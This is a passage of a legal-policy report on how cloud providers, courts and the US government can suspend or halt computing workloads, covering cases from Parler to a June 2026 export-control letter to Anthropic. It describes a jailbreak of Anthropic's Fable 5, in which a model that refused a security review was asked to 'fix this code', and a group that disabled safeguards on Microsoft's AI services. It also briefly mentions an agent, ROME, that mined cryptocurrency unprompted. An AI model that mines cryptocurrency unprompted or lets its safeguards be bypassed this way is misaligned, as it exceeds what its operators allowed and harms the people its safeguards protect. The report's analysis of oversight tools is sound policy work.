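Many organisations buy cloud services from a reseller, and either the reseller or the cloud provider can suspend them. According to Google Cloud's documentation for resellers, a reseller can suspend a customer, for example for late payment, and Google may do so in rare cases for possible violations of Google's terms. The reseller sets the customer's terms of use and has to provide an acceptable explanation for the suspension. The customer must then work with the reseller to get the suspension lifted, even though the reseller may know nothing about the alert that led to it.

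The reseller cannot easily find out either. It can disable billing to stop charges on a project, but Google Cloud will not give it access to a customer's project, even if the reseller administers the billing account. The provider may therefore send an urgent question about a strange job to the reseller, which passes it to the customer, and the answer has to come back the same way. According to Google Cloud's change log, Google added a clarification to its partner terms in July 2026 about dealing with potential abuse by customers who are not bound by Google's own terms.

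The 2012 federal terms of AWS required written notice of a suspension to the agency's contracting officer. This made sure that someone at the agency heard about it, but a contracting officer manages purchases and may not know which engineer to call.

The two contracts can also differ. Suppose the provider's terms allow it to suspend on a mere security risk, while the reseller has promised its customer 48 hours' notice. If the provider acts at once, the customer may have a claim against the reseller for a halt the reseller could not prevent. Resellers can avoid this by copying the provider's suspension grounds into their own contracts. Customers should ask for a named contact at the provider whom they can reach directly in an emergency.

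### Parler and AWS, January 2021

Parler, a social network popular with the American right, ran on AWS. On January 9, 2021, three days after the attack on the US Capitol, AWS told Parler that it would suspend Parler's account at the end of the next day. For several weeks, AWS had been sending Parler examples of posts that encouraged violence, and it did not believe Parler could remove such posts effectively. Parler went offline and sued on January 11, asking the federal court in Seattle to order AWS to restore its service.

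On January 21, Judge Barbara Rothstein refused to order AWS to restore Parler's service while the case continued. Parler argued that the contract gave it 30 days to correct a breach. But another clause allowed AWS to terminate immediately whenever it had the right to suspend, and the judge found that Parler was unlikely to win on this point. Parler also alleged that AWS had acted to help Twitter, an AWS customer that competed with Parler, but offered little evidence. The ruling was preliminary, but Parler remained offline until it found another host in February.

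AWS has changed its contract since it suspended Parler. Under the June 2026 version, the right to suspend no longer leads directly to termination if the customer can still remedy the problem. A customer in Parler's position could now argue more strongly against termination, but AWS could still suspend it just as quickly.

### Microsoft and an Israeli military unit, 2025

On August 6, 2025, the *Guardian* and two partner publications reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing a vast number of recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft opened a review nine days later. On September 25 its president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled certain storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, because Microsoft's terms did not allow mass surveillance of civilians.

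Microsoft worked from its own business records, such as accounts and internal messages, and did not read the customer's content. This supports the view that a provider can learn much about a workload without inspecting its contents, although here reporters had told the company what to look for. The suspension was narrow, since the ministry kept its other services, and it was also slow. The *Guardian* reported that the unit had moved the data out of Microsoft's Dutch data centre within days of the first article, so much of the activity the suspension was meant to stop had probably already moved elsewhere.

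### Google Cloud and Railway, May 2026

Railway, a company that runs software for about three million users, had servers on Google Cloud, AWS and in its own facilities. On May 19, 2026, Google automatically suspended Railway's account along with many others. In *Incident Report*, Railway's account of the outage, Khanduri and De Arkland (2026) call the suspension incorrect and report that Google did not contact customers beforehand.

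Railway's monitoring noticed failures at 22:10 UTC, and its engineers found the cause at 22:19. They contacted Google three minutes later, and at 22:29 Railway had access to its account again. (The report puts the suspension itself at 22:20, which cannot be right if the engineers had already found it.)

By then Google's systems had stopped every server and cut off the disks. The last disk came back at 23:54 and the network at about 01:30 the next morning. Workloads on AWS and on Railway's own machines had kept running, but users soon could not reach them because the system that directed traffic to them was on Google Cloud. Railway ended the emergency phase at 06:14, almost eight hours after regaining its account. InfoQ's *Google Cloud Suspends Railway's Production Account, Causing Eight-Hour Platform-Wide Outage* (2026) reports that users could not retrieve their own backups while the dashboard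 was down.

Google had given no public explanation when InfoQ covered the case. TechRadar's *We are livid and still trying to get all the details* (2026) reports that Google had detected a surge in abuse across many accounts, particularly cryptocurrency mining, and had already warned affected users that it might lock them out. This seems to conflict with Railway's statement that no one had contacted it, but both could be true if Google warned other customers but not Railway, or if a warning went to an address nobody checked.

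Railway was spending at least $10 million a year with Google Cloud, according to a report in *The Register* cited by TechRadar. Google's 2018 safeguards for established customers may still not have applied, since they concerned suspected fraud, and a sweep against mining is a different process. Google reversed its decision within about 20 minutes, but the services took hours to recover. Anyone planning a halt therefore has to count the time needed to restart everything as part of the harm from a brief mistake.

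### How much discretion a provider should have

Speed is the best argument for giving providers wide discretion. OpenAI's agents made progress within hours in July 2026, so a provider that had to prove a breach first, or wait for a judge, would often act too late. Providers can also see activity that nobody else can. Google can see a surge of mining across hundreds of accounts, while each customer sees only its own bill and a court learns of the surge only when someone brings a case.

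The Railway suspension shows how much damage one mistaken automated decision can do when it applies to an entire account. A provider also has less reason to check each alert if its contract limits what it pays for mistakes.

Commercial motives are harder to assess. Cloud companies sell their own AI models while renting machines to rival developers, and AWS's agreement preserves its right to compete with its customers. A provider could use a vague suspicion as a pretext to slow a competitor down. Parler could not show that AWS had such a motive in January 2021, but it had less than two weeks to find evidence, and AWS would have held most of the relevant documents. In practice, providers' reluctance to lose revenue by suspending a large customer may matter more. Microsoft acted against the Israeli unit only after journalists had exposed what the unit was doing.

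A minister who lacks the power to order a shutdown can still put pressure on a provider that depends on public contracts and licences. If the provider complies, the customer sees an ordinary contractual suspension and may never learn that an official asked for it. AWS's contract lets it terminate service at a government's request even if the official cites no law.

These objections apply more strongly to long or broad suspensions than to a provider's initial response. A contract can reasonably let a provider, or its software, pause one job on suspicion alone, but it should require a person to confirm the evidence before the provider suspends a whole account, unless serious harm is imminent.

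Existing contracts contain most of the wording needed for this. AWS's clause protects third parties who are not AWS customers. Microsoft's limits a suspension to what is reasonably necessary. Google promises to lift an immediate suspension once the cause is resolved and, if the customer asks, to explain the reason for it unless the law forbids that. A large customer negotiating its own contract could ask for all of these terms, and for a requirement that a named person approve any suspension of the entire account.

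## Court orders to halt a workload

A provider's contract with its customer gives outsiders no rights. If an agent on rented machines attacks a hospital, the hospital can ask the provider to suspend the customer but cannot require it to. A court can order the provider to act, and the same order can cover other companies whose help is needed, such as a domain registrar. To get an order, the applicant needs a legal claim and supporting evidence.

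### Who can ask

A victim can sue the person running the workload, the company that supplies it, or both. In April 2026 a woman using the name Jane Doe sued OpenAI in a California state court, alleging that a former boyfriend had used ChatGPT to stalk and threaten her. Her claims included negligence and defective design, and she did not name him as a defendant.

OpenAI had already suspended the alleged stalker's account on April 8, the day before the plaintiff sued, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). But the complaint alleged that OpenAI had also deactivated the account in August 2025, and that an employee had restored it the next day. A court order would prevent OpenAI from restoring it again. The plaintiff's *Ex Parte Application for TRO* (2026) asked the judge to bar the man from every OpenAI product and to make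 the company check for new accounts. On April 13, Judge Harold Kahn ordered the account to stay suspended until a hearing on May 6. OpenAI's lawyers argued against a complete ban, but nobody spoke for the user. *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (2026), a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, raises concerns about his lack of representation.

A provider rarely needs a court order to stop a workload on its own machines, because its contract already allows it to. It goes to court when the people it locks out keep coming back or also use another company's machines. In a New York case from May 2026, the defendants had allegedly opened more than 580 fraudulent Microsoft customer accounts to obtain certificates that made malware look like trusted software. Microsoft had revoked more than 200 certificates in October 2025 without stopping them, according to internetcases'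 *Microsoft secures court order disrupting malware code-signing operation*. The court granted an injunction that also covered a domain registrar and an outside hosting company, partly to preserve the virtual machines there. Microsoft's claims included hacking, racketeering, trademark infringement and breach of contract.

Prosecutors and some agencies can sue for an injunction where a statute authorises it. They need not have been harmed themselves, but the statute must cover the conduct.

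### A restraining order without notice

In federal court, the quickest order is a temporary restraining order, which keeps matters as they are until both sides can be heard. A judge may grant one after hearing only the applicant. Rule 65 of the *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure* sets out the procedure:

1. The applicant files a complaint and a motion for the order, and often asks the court to seal both so that the other side does not find out.
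2. Someone swears to specific facts, in an affidavit or in the complaint itself. Under Rule 65(b), those facts must show that immediate and irreparable injury will result before the other side can be heard. An injury is irreparable if money paid later would not put it right.
3. The applicant's lawyer certifies in writing what they did to notify the other side, and why the court should not require notice.
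4. The judge decides whether the applicant will probably win, whether the harm is likely without an order, which side would suffer more from a wrong decision, and where the public interest lies.
5. The judge writes the date and hour on the order, and explains in it why the injury is irreparable and why there was no notice.
6. The applicant delivers the order to everyone who must act on it.
7. The order expires after 14 days at most, unless the judge finds good cause to extend it for the same period again or the restrained party agrees to longer.
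8. The court holds a hearing at the earliest possible time on whether to replace the order with a preliminary injunction, which can last until the case ends. The restrained party can ask for an earlier end on two days' notice.

Private applicants normally have to provide security as well, in case the order turns out to be wrong.

Google used the full 28-day period against the unidentified operators of BadBox 2.0, a network of hijacked devices. *Google LLC v. Does 1-25* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025) records that the court issued a restraining order on May 30, 2025, and on June 6 extended it until June 27.

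An applicant can often justify seeking an order to halt a computing job without telling the customer, because a customer who hears of the application can copy the model, restart it elsewhere and wipe the logs. Irreparable injury is harder to prove, particularly if the applicant cannot see what the job is doing.

### Disconnecting a hosting company: Pricewert, 2009

The closest precedent for halting a hosted workload is the Federal Trade Commission's case against Pricewert, a hosting company that traded as 3FN. The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, accused Pricewert of hosting spyware, child sexual abuse images and the control servers of botnets (networks of hijacked computers).

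On June 2, 2009, a federal judge in San Jose ordered the data centres that housed Pricewert's machines to disconnect them at once, without telling the company. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Ex Parte Temporary Restraining Order and Order to Show Cause* (2009) says secrecy was needed because Pricewert operated through shell companies and mail drops, its managers were abroad, and it was likely to move the harmful code or warn its criminal customers. The data centres also had to lock Pricewert's staff out, keep their own records about the company and prevent the destruction of data on the machines.

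Three data centres complied, and more than 15,000 websites went down, according to FindLaw. Some belonged to customers who may have been lawful and whom the judge had not known about. These customers began writing to the court, and on June 5 the judge told the FTC to propose a remedy. On June 15 the court issued a preliminary injunction that kept the disconnection in place but appointed a receiver, an independent manager, to return the lawful customers' data. By January 2010 the receiver had handled 59 claims, and only three claimants still lacked their data, according to the court's *Order on Motions for Default Judgment and for Appointment of Liquidating Receiver* (2010). The shutdown became permanent that year, and the receiver was to sell the servers (FTC, 2010).

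On June 2 the judge had only the FTC's evidence, and the FTC was investigating Pricewert, not its customers. Anyone seeking a similar order against a cloud reseller or GPU host should tell the judge who else uses the machines and include a way for those users to recover their data, starting on the order's first day.

The wording of an order also matters, because a provider will follow it literally. The 2009 order required disconnection from the internet and "all other networks", but did not require the machines to be switched off. A lone server could have kept computing with whatever it already held, while a training run spread across many servers would have stopped and lost its unsaved work. An applicant who wants a job paused with its memory intact has to ask for that explicitly.

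The data centres were not defendants either. Rule 65(d) binds only the parties, their staff and agents, and others "in active concert or participation" with them, and only if they have actual notice of the order. The judge therefore declared that any data centre that kept serving Pricewert after receiving the order would count as one of Pricewert's representatives. Another court might not go so far. In *Blockowicz v. Williams* (2010), a federal appeals court in Chicago refused to enforce an injunction against a website operator that had merely left a defendant's defamatory posts online. Applicants can avoid the argument by also suing the provider, as Jane Doe did, or by asking for a separate order under the All Writs Act.

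### The government's other tools

Section 1345 of title 18 of the U.S. Code, headed *Injunctions against fraud*, lets the Attorney General sue anyone who is "violating or about to violate" the federal laws on mail, wire and bank fraud. It also covers some false claims, banking offences and health-care offences. At any point in the case, the judge may issue any restraining order needed to prevent a continuing and substantial injury to the people the suit is meant to protect. Raspanti and Abay (2024) describe this 1984 law as relatively untapped, although prosecutors used it against frauds during the COVID pandemic.

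A court order can come quickly. The U.S. Department of Justice filed its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2017) against the Kelihos botnet in Alaska's federal court on April 4, 2017, and the court issued its order the next day. But the offences listed in section 1345 do not include hacking as such. Prosecutors in botnet cases have relied on wire fraud and on a second statute, section 2521, which allows injunctions against illegal interception of communications. An agent that breaks into a company and deletes its files may have committed neither wire fraud nor illegal interception.

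A search warrant under Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure requires probable cause, meaning a fair probability that officers will find evidence of a crime or property used in one. A federal officer or prosecutor applies to a magistrate judge, by telephone if necessary, without notifying the suspect. The workload stops if officers remove the server, but keeps running if they only copy a disk. For data held by a cloud provider, prosecutors normally use a warrant under the Stored Communications Act, which requires the provider to hand over copies but does not stop the workload. The act also lets an agency require a provider to preserve existing records for 90 days, renewable for another 90, while it seeks a warrant. Preservation can save logs, but it does not halt the workload that may be altering them.

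A warrant can allow investigators to delete software as well as collect evidence. In April 2021, a federal court in Houston let the FBI remotely enter hundreds of privately owned email servers, copy the back doors that hackers had installed there and delete them. The FBI treated the back doors as property it could seize. It left the rest of each server running, so investigators may be able to use a warrant to stop one program without seizing the whole machine.

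Forfeiture law covers property used in crime or gained from it. A court can bar a suspect from selling or moving such property, sometimes for up to 14 days without notice, so that it is still there if the government wins. A GPU server under such an order can keep running its workload unless the order also bars using the server or officers take it under a seizure warrant.

All of these measures may depend on help from a company that has done nothing wrong. The All Writs Act, which dates from 1789, lets federal courts issue orders "necessary or appropriate" to support their jurisdiction. In *United States v. New York Telephone* (1977), the FBI was investigating illegal gambling and had permission to record the numbers dialled from two telephones. The phone company declined to provide the lines that the FBI needed to do this without being noticed. The Supreme Court held that a judge could compel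 it to help, for three reasons:

- The company was not far removed from the matter, because the suspects were using its equipment.
- The help was not unreasonably burdensome. The company used the same recording devices itself, and the government would pay.
- The FBI had no other practical way to carry out the court's order.

A cloud provider hosting a suspicious job would meet the first condition as easily as the phone company did. Pausing an account would probably meet the second, since providers do it every day. Stopping one model among forty on a shared cluster might require the provider to build a new tool, and the law is unsettled on whether a court can order that. In February 2016, a magistrate judge in California ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI unlock an iPhone. Another in Brooklyn refused to order Apple's help in a similar case. The government found another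 way into the California phone, and no appeals court ruled on the question.

The All Writs Act only supports a case or order that already exists, so a prosecutor who has no ground for halting a workload cannot use the act to create one.

| Tool | Who can ask | What they must show | Effect on a running job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restraining order, Rule 65(b) | Anyone with a legal claim | Sworn facts showing a probable win and immediate, irreparable injury | Stops it, if the order says so |
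| Injunction, section 1345 | The Attorney General | A listed fraud, under way or about to happen | Stops it, if the order says so |
| Warrant to copy data | Prosecutors and federal officers | Probable cause | None |
| Warrant to seize machines or software | Prosecutors and federal officers | Probable cause | Stops whatever they seize |
| Forfeiture restraint | Prosecutors | Normally, probable cause that the property can be forfeited | None, unless it also bars use of the machines |
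| All Writs Act order | Someone who already has a case or order | That a third party's help is necessary and not too burdensome | Makes the third party help carry out another order |

### Coreflood, 2011

The FBI used several of these tools at once against Coreflood, malicious software that recorded keystrokes on hundreds of thousands of infected computers so that criminals could empty bank accounts. Each copy regularly contacted a control server for instructions. The U.S. Department of Justice explained in *Department of Justice Takes Action to Disable International Botnet* that the software went on recording if no server answered. Seizing the servers would therefore cut off the criminals but leave the software running on the infected computers.

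Prosecutors filed a civil complaint against 13 unidentified "John Does" in Connecticut on April 11, 2011, and the court granted a restraining order without notice the next day. That day, officers used search warrants to take five control servers and a seizure warrant to take the internet domains through which infected machines found them. The restraining order let the government put its own servers in their place. When an infected computer in the United States contacted a control server for instructions, the government's server sent a command that stopped the software.

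The software tried to start again whenever someone restarted the computer, so the government had to keep its server running and repeat the command. The government emailed the court papers to the defendants' last known addresses on April 13 and sent printed copies a week later. None of the defendants appeared in court.

On April 25 the judge replaced the restraining order with a preliminary injunction. Her reasoning in the U.S. District Court for the District of Connecticut's *Preliminary Injunction* (2011) follows section 1345. She found it reasonably likely that the government could show that the fraud was continuing, that the computers' owners faced a continuing and substantial injury, and that the order would reduce that injury. The injunction allowed commands only to computers that the authorities reasonably determined to be in the United States. The FBI could keep only the network address,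 port and time of contact from what those machines sent. Owners could opt out if they wanted to keep the software running.

By April 22, daily signals from infected machines had fallen by nearly 90% in the United States and by more than 75% abroad, according to the *Government's Supplemental Memorandum in Support of Preliminary Injunction* (2011). Prosecutors cited the difference as evidence that the order was working. But computers abroad had received no stop commands, so much of the decline must have had other causes. The memorandum points to the seizures, which prevented Coreflood from updating itself and gave antivirus companies time to catch up. The stop command also ended the theft of data while victims cleaned their machines, an effect that the signal count does not measure. One hospital network found about 2,000 of its 14,000 computers infected and could repair them without losing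 more data.

The government relied on written consent rather than the court's order for the further step of removing the software. By June the FBI had sent some 19,000 uninstall commands, all to computers of 24 organisations that had consented (Krebs on Security, 2011). It then planned to shut down its substitute server. Coreflood would start running again on any machine that still had it, but the criminals could not use the seized domains to reach it.

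Coreflood was unusually easy to stop because it requested commands from a server and followed them no matter who controlled the server. A training job on rented GPUs does not do this, so a court would have to direct its order at the provider, which can pause the job from its control panel. Combining a seizure with a halt would still be useful, because seizing an agent's control server might leave the agent running, and halting the agent without a seizure might leave its operator free to start it again.

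### Storm-2139, 2024–2025

Private parties can use the same procedure, as Microsoft did in a suit over its hosted AI service. The company alleged that a group it calls Storm-2139 had used customers' exposed credentials to get into AI services, disabled safeguards and resold the access. Microsoft filed the suit under seal in the Eastern District of Virginia, when it could not yet name any of the ten defendants. Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024) gives the filing date as December 19, 2024.

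The court issued a temporary restraining order and a preliminary injunction that let Microsoft seize a website the group depended on. The filings became public on January 10, 2025, which was 22 days after the suit began (Grande, 2025, *Microsoft Pushes To Thwart 'Scheme' To Bypass AI Security*). On February 27 Microsoft filed an amended complaint against four named people in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

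The case went from ten unknown defendants to four named ones in ten weeks, and the court had authorised the seizure well before the four were named. The seizure helped to identify defendants. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), members of the group began blaming one another once the court papers were public, and some emailed Microsoft's lawyers with accusations.

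The order gave Microsoft control of a website that belonged to someone else. Microsoft did not need an order to halt workloads inside Azure, because it controls access to Azure. A cloud provider facing a dangerous customer is likely to use the courts in the same way, suspending the account itself and asking a judge for an order covering anything it does not control.

### Urgent injunctions in England

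In England, an applicant can ask the High Court for an injunction without notifying the other side if there is a good reason for secrecy or no time to give notice. A judge can hear the most urgent cases by telephone at night. Under *American Cyanamid v Ethicon* (1975), the applicant normally has to show that there is a serious issue to be tried, which is easier than showing that it would probably win. The judge then considers whether money could compensate either side later and where the balance of convenience lies.

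An applicant who seeks an injunction in the other side's absence owes the court a duty of full and frank disclosure. The applicant must present the absent side's best points to the judge, including facts that proper inquiries would have revealed. For a suspicious workload, these would include the detector's false-alarm rate, any innocent explanation and the other customers on the same machines. If the applicant leaves out something important, the court may cancel the injunction even if it was otherwise justified. American lawyers have a similar professional duty when they appear before a judge without the other side. English courts also normally require the applicant to promise to pay for losses if the order proves wrong, and set an early date to hear the other side.

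English judges will make orders against "persons unknown". In *PML v Persons Unknown* (2018), the High Court granted an injunction against an unidentified hacker who was threatening to publish a company's stolen data. A provider that learns of an injunction and knowingly helps to defeat it risks punishment for contempt, even if it was not a party to the case.

### When no one has been harmed yet

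These procedures have mostly dealt with criminals who were already injuring people. Suppose instead that nobody has been hurt, but a monitoring system detects what looks like a large training run on GPUs rented by a shell company, and the resulting model may be able to help people break into power stations.

An applicant does not need to know the defendant's name. Coreflood and Storm-2139 both began with John Doe defendants, and courts accept notice by email or on a website. However, the study-help company Chegg won an injunction against unknown defendants only on its second attempt, after it had produced new facts (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Preliminary Injunction*, 2023). An applicant should at least be able to identify the account or machines, so that the provider knows what to stop.

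Finding a legal claim is much harder:

- **A potential victim** has little to sue on. The federal hacking statute lets private parties sue only if they have suffered damage or loss, and a negligence claim normally requires an injury too.
- **The provider** may have a claim if the customer lied about who it was or broke the contract. But it can suspend the customer without a judge.
- **The Attorney General** can act before a fraud takes place. A false identity used to obtain computing might qualify as wire fraud, but training a model under one's own name and paying the bill would not.
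- **The FTC** can seek an injunction against a company that is about to engage in an unfair practice, which includes one likely to cause consumers substantial injury. This does not require proof of intent. The FTC would still have to show that training the model, before anyone has released or used it, was likely to injure consumers.

Under section 229D of title 18 of the U.S. Code, the government can obtain an injunction against preparation for a chemical weapons offence, and section 177 does the same for biological weapons. If a workload's purpose were to design a nerve agent for use, prosecutors could seek an injunction before anyone made the agent. No similar federal statute covers preparing a model with dangerous hacking capabilities.

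An agent that acts on its own creates a different gap, because wire fraud requires a person who intends to defraud, and the hacking offences also require a guilty state of mind. When the ROME agent began mining cryptocurrency unprompted, its developers intended neither fraud nor hacking. A victim that suffered damage could sue them for carelessness. A state attorney general might argue that a runaway agent is a public nuisance, a claim that allows courts to stop serious threats to the public, but applying it to a computing job would be new.

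Even if the applicant has a valid claim, an alert may be too weak as evidence. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the Supreme Court required applicants for a preliminary injunction to show that irreparable harm is likely, not merely possible. In the earlier example, a 9% chance that an alert was right justified a short pause, but it would not satisfy a judge who has to find harm likely, however large the possible loss. Some federal appeals courts don't require the applicant to show a probable win if the claim raises serious questions and the applicant would suffer much greater hardship than the other side, but they still require likely harm.

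A provider's contract can justify halting a workload on evidence that would not persuade a court. An outsider who has only an alert may do better to first ask a court to order that the logs be preserved and the customer identified. American courts can allow this kind of evidence-gathering early in a John Doe case, and English courts can order a company caught up in someone else's wrongdoing to disclose who is responsible. Courts in both countries still require some evidence of a legal wrong, and the workload keeps running while the applicant looks for more.

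## Orders from the United States government

As of December 2026, no federal statute gives an American official a general power to stop a domestic workload (a job that an American customer runs on machines in the United States) on suspicion. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would create such a power. An official with the power to order a halt could act on the day of the alert without a judge, whereas a court has to wait until someone brings it a case.

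Neither the president nor other officials can order a private company to stop work without a statute. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, because no law authorised it. An official who wants to halt a computing job has to use a law written for another purpose, and most of the laws that might apply require a foreign connection.

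### Export controls

The Export Administration Regulations, administered by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, require companies to get a licence before they send certain goods, software and technology abroad. Releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States also counts as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. A wilful violation can lead to 20 years in prison.

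The bureau normally creates a new licence requirement by publishing a rule. An is-informed letter is faster because it takes effect as soon as the bureau notifies a particular company that it needs a licence. An official can give the notice orally, with a written version to follow within two working days. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. Commerce does not publish the letters, though a public rule often follows.

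A temporary denial order targets a person or company instead of a product. The bureau can obtain one from a senior Commerce official without hearing the other side if it shows that the order is necessary to prevent an imminent violation. It doesn't have to know when the violation will happen, as long as there is sufficient reason to think one is likely. The order lasts up to 180 days and can be renewed. In April 2022 the bureau used one to cut the Russian airline Aeroflot off from American parts and servicing.

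The government can use either tool on the basis of suspicion, but only if an export is involved. If an American company's American staff train a model in Virginia and keep it there, they export nothing, so neither tool applies, however alarming the model is.

Section 744.6 of the regulations could apply to a workload on American machines, because it bars Americans from supporting certain foreign weapons programmes and military intelligence services even if nothing leaves the country. In May 2025 the bureau warned that this could cover cloud providers that knowingly help to train AI models for such uses. The bureau can also inform a provider that it needs a licence because its services *could* involve such support. If a customer might be a front for Chinese military intelligence, an official could therefore require the provider to stop serving it until the provider has a licence. The suspicion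 has to concern who will use the work, so strange behaviour by an agent would not be enough on its own.

### The June 2026 letter to Anthropic

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that invited AI developers to let the government examine advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The order expressly stated that it created no mandatory licensing, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on two models that were already on the market.

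Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. They share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a few trusted partners for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised concerns with the White House, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

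The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required the company, "until further notice", to get an individual licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. The requirement also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that he threatened criminal and civil penalties.

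Lutnick relied on two legal grounds, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out:

- **Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA)** lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.
- **Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations** lets the bureau require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

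Anthropic disabled both models for everyone within hours, because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

The order concerned access to a model and did not require any cloud provider to halt a rented workload. An agent that used Fable 5 lost access to the model that evening, but the servers running the agent stayed on.

### Two accounts of why it happened

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts the government's side as told by David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI. According to Sacks, a "highly credible trusted partner" showed the administration a jailbreak, a technique for bypassing a model's safeguards. He said that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable, and that Anthropic refused the administration's request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. He described the export control as a reluctant last resort against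 a company that had put its product ahead of safety.

Anthropic disputed both the danger and the process. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. The company had reviewed a demonstration in which Fable found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and said other public models could find them without any bypass. It argued that if everyone's models were recalled on such grounds, nearly all new releases would stop. According to the think tank CEPA, Anthropic also said it had received a 90-minute ultimatum and that nobody had genuinely asked for its cooperation.

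Anthropic later published test results on the first point. The Amazon report included one working demonstration of how to exploit a vulnerability, and every model Anthropic tested could reproduce it, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5. Katie Moussouris, a security expert whom Anthropic asked to assess the research, concluded that the controls harmed American cybersecurity. CEPA describes the bypass as little more than asking Fable to "fix this code" after it had refused to review the code for security problems.

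These findings come from Anthropic and a reviewer it chose, but the government has not published a technical evaluation to compare them with. The government did have some reason for concern. Mayer Brown considers the public reports of the models' offensive abilities a factual basis for the finding that foreign military intelligence might exploit them. A bypass that exposed those abilities in Fable would have been serious, but on the published evidence this one did not expose them.

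It is less clear whether the government asked first. On June 18, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House of Representatives asked Lutnick whether it had. In the same letter (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026), they asked how long Commerce had waited before issuing the order, whether Anthropic had a chance to fix the problem, and who could decide to restore access.

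### How the controls ended

On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter, which dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the restrictions on Fable 5 stayed as they were, and that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

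Commerce lifted the controls on both models on June 30, eighteen days after imposing them, and Anthropic restored access the next day. By then the company had trained an additional safety filter, which it said blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also stopped harmless programming requests more often. It had also promised the government early access to important new models, prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for joint research.

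These conditions came out of what Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* calls intense, daily talks, not from the June 12 letter. A company that receives such a letter has to negotiate to bring its product back online without knowing what will satisfy the official who sent it. This gives the official a great deal of leverage, including over matters that have little to do with the original alert.

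### Is remote access an export?

When a user sends Fable 5 a question, the answer goes to the user but the model stays on Anthropic's servers. Whether anything has been exported depends on what the government is trying to control, and Rozenshtein distinguishes three possibilities.

The first is the model's weights, the numbers someone would need to run their own copy. They fit export law best, because a person who receives them has the technology itself. But ordinary users never receive them, so a control on weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, including some who might be needed to fix a flaw.

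The second is the model's answers. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item, and instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. That would support a ban on such answers, but to justify a ban on all foreign use, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block them.

The government's case is weakest for the third, use of the model itself. Mayer Brown points to advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 in which the bureau said that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives neither the technology nor the source code. Companies have relied on these opinions for years. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to give the bureau authority over remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the bureau already had it.

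The government can reply that advisory opinions do not bind it forever, and that Congress wrote the provision on emerging technologies so that Commerce could act before the rules were updated. But that provision requires interagency and public-notice steps, and the four House members asked whether Commerce had followed them before it treated the models as an emerging technology. The second legal ground is weak for a different reason. It concerns military intelligence in particular countries, while Lutnick's order also covered people from other countries and people with no connection to intelligence work.

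Anthropic complied and negotiated instead of suing, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued. If the June interpretation is right, Commerce could make a similar argument about rented computers and require a cloud provider to get a licence before any foreign national uses a particular cluster. Such an order would not affect a workload run entirely by Americans unless the provider could not distinguish them from other users.

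### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

Chinese companies need a licence to buy the most advanced American chips, but until recently they could often rent the same chips in a third country without one. In a 2009 opinion, reaffirmed in 2014, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had said that the export regulations did not cover computing capacity supplied through the cloud, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A new rule to close this gap took effect on November 19, 2026.

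Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence to export advanced chips if it knows they will go to a data centre that provides a significant amount of computing to certain companies. These are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The rule does not define renting out a chip as an export.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 of them. Data centres that share work as one system count together, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by splitting a customer's job between linked buildings.

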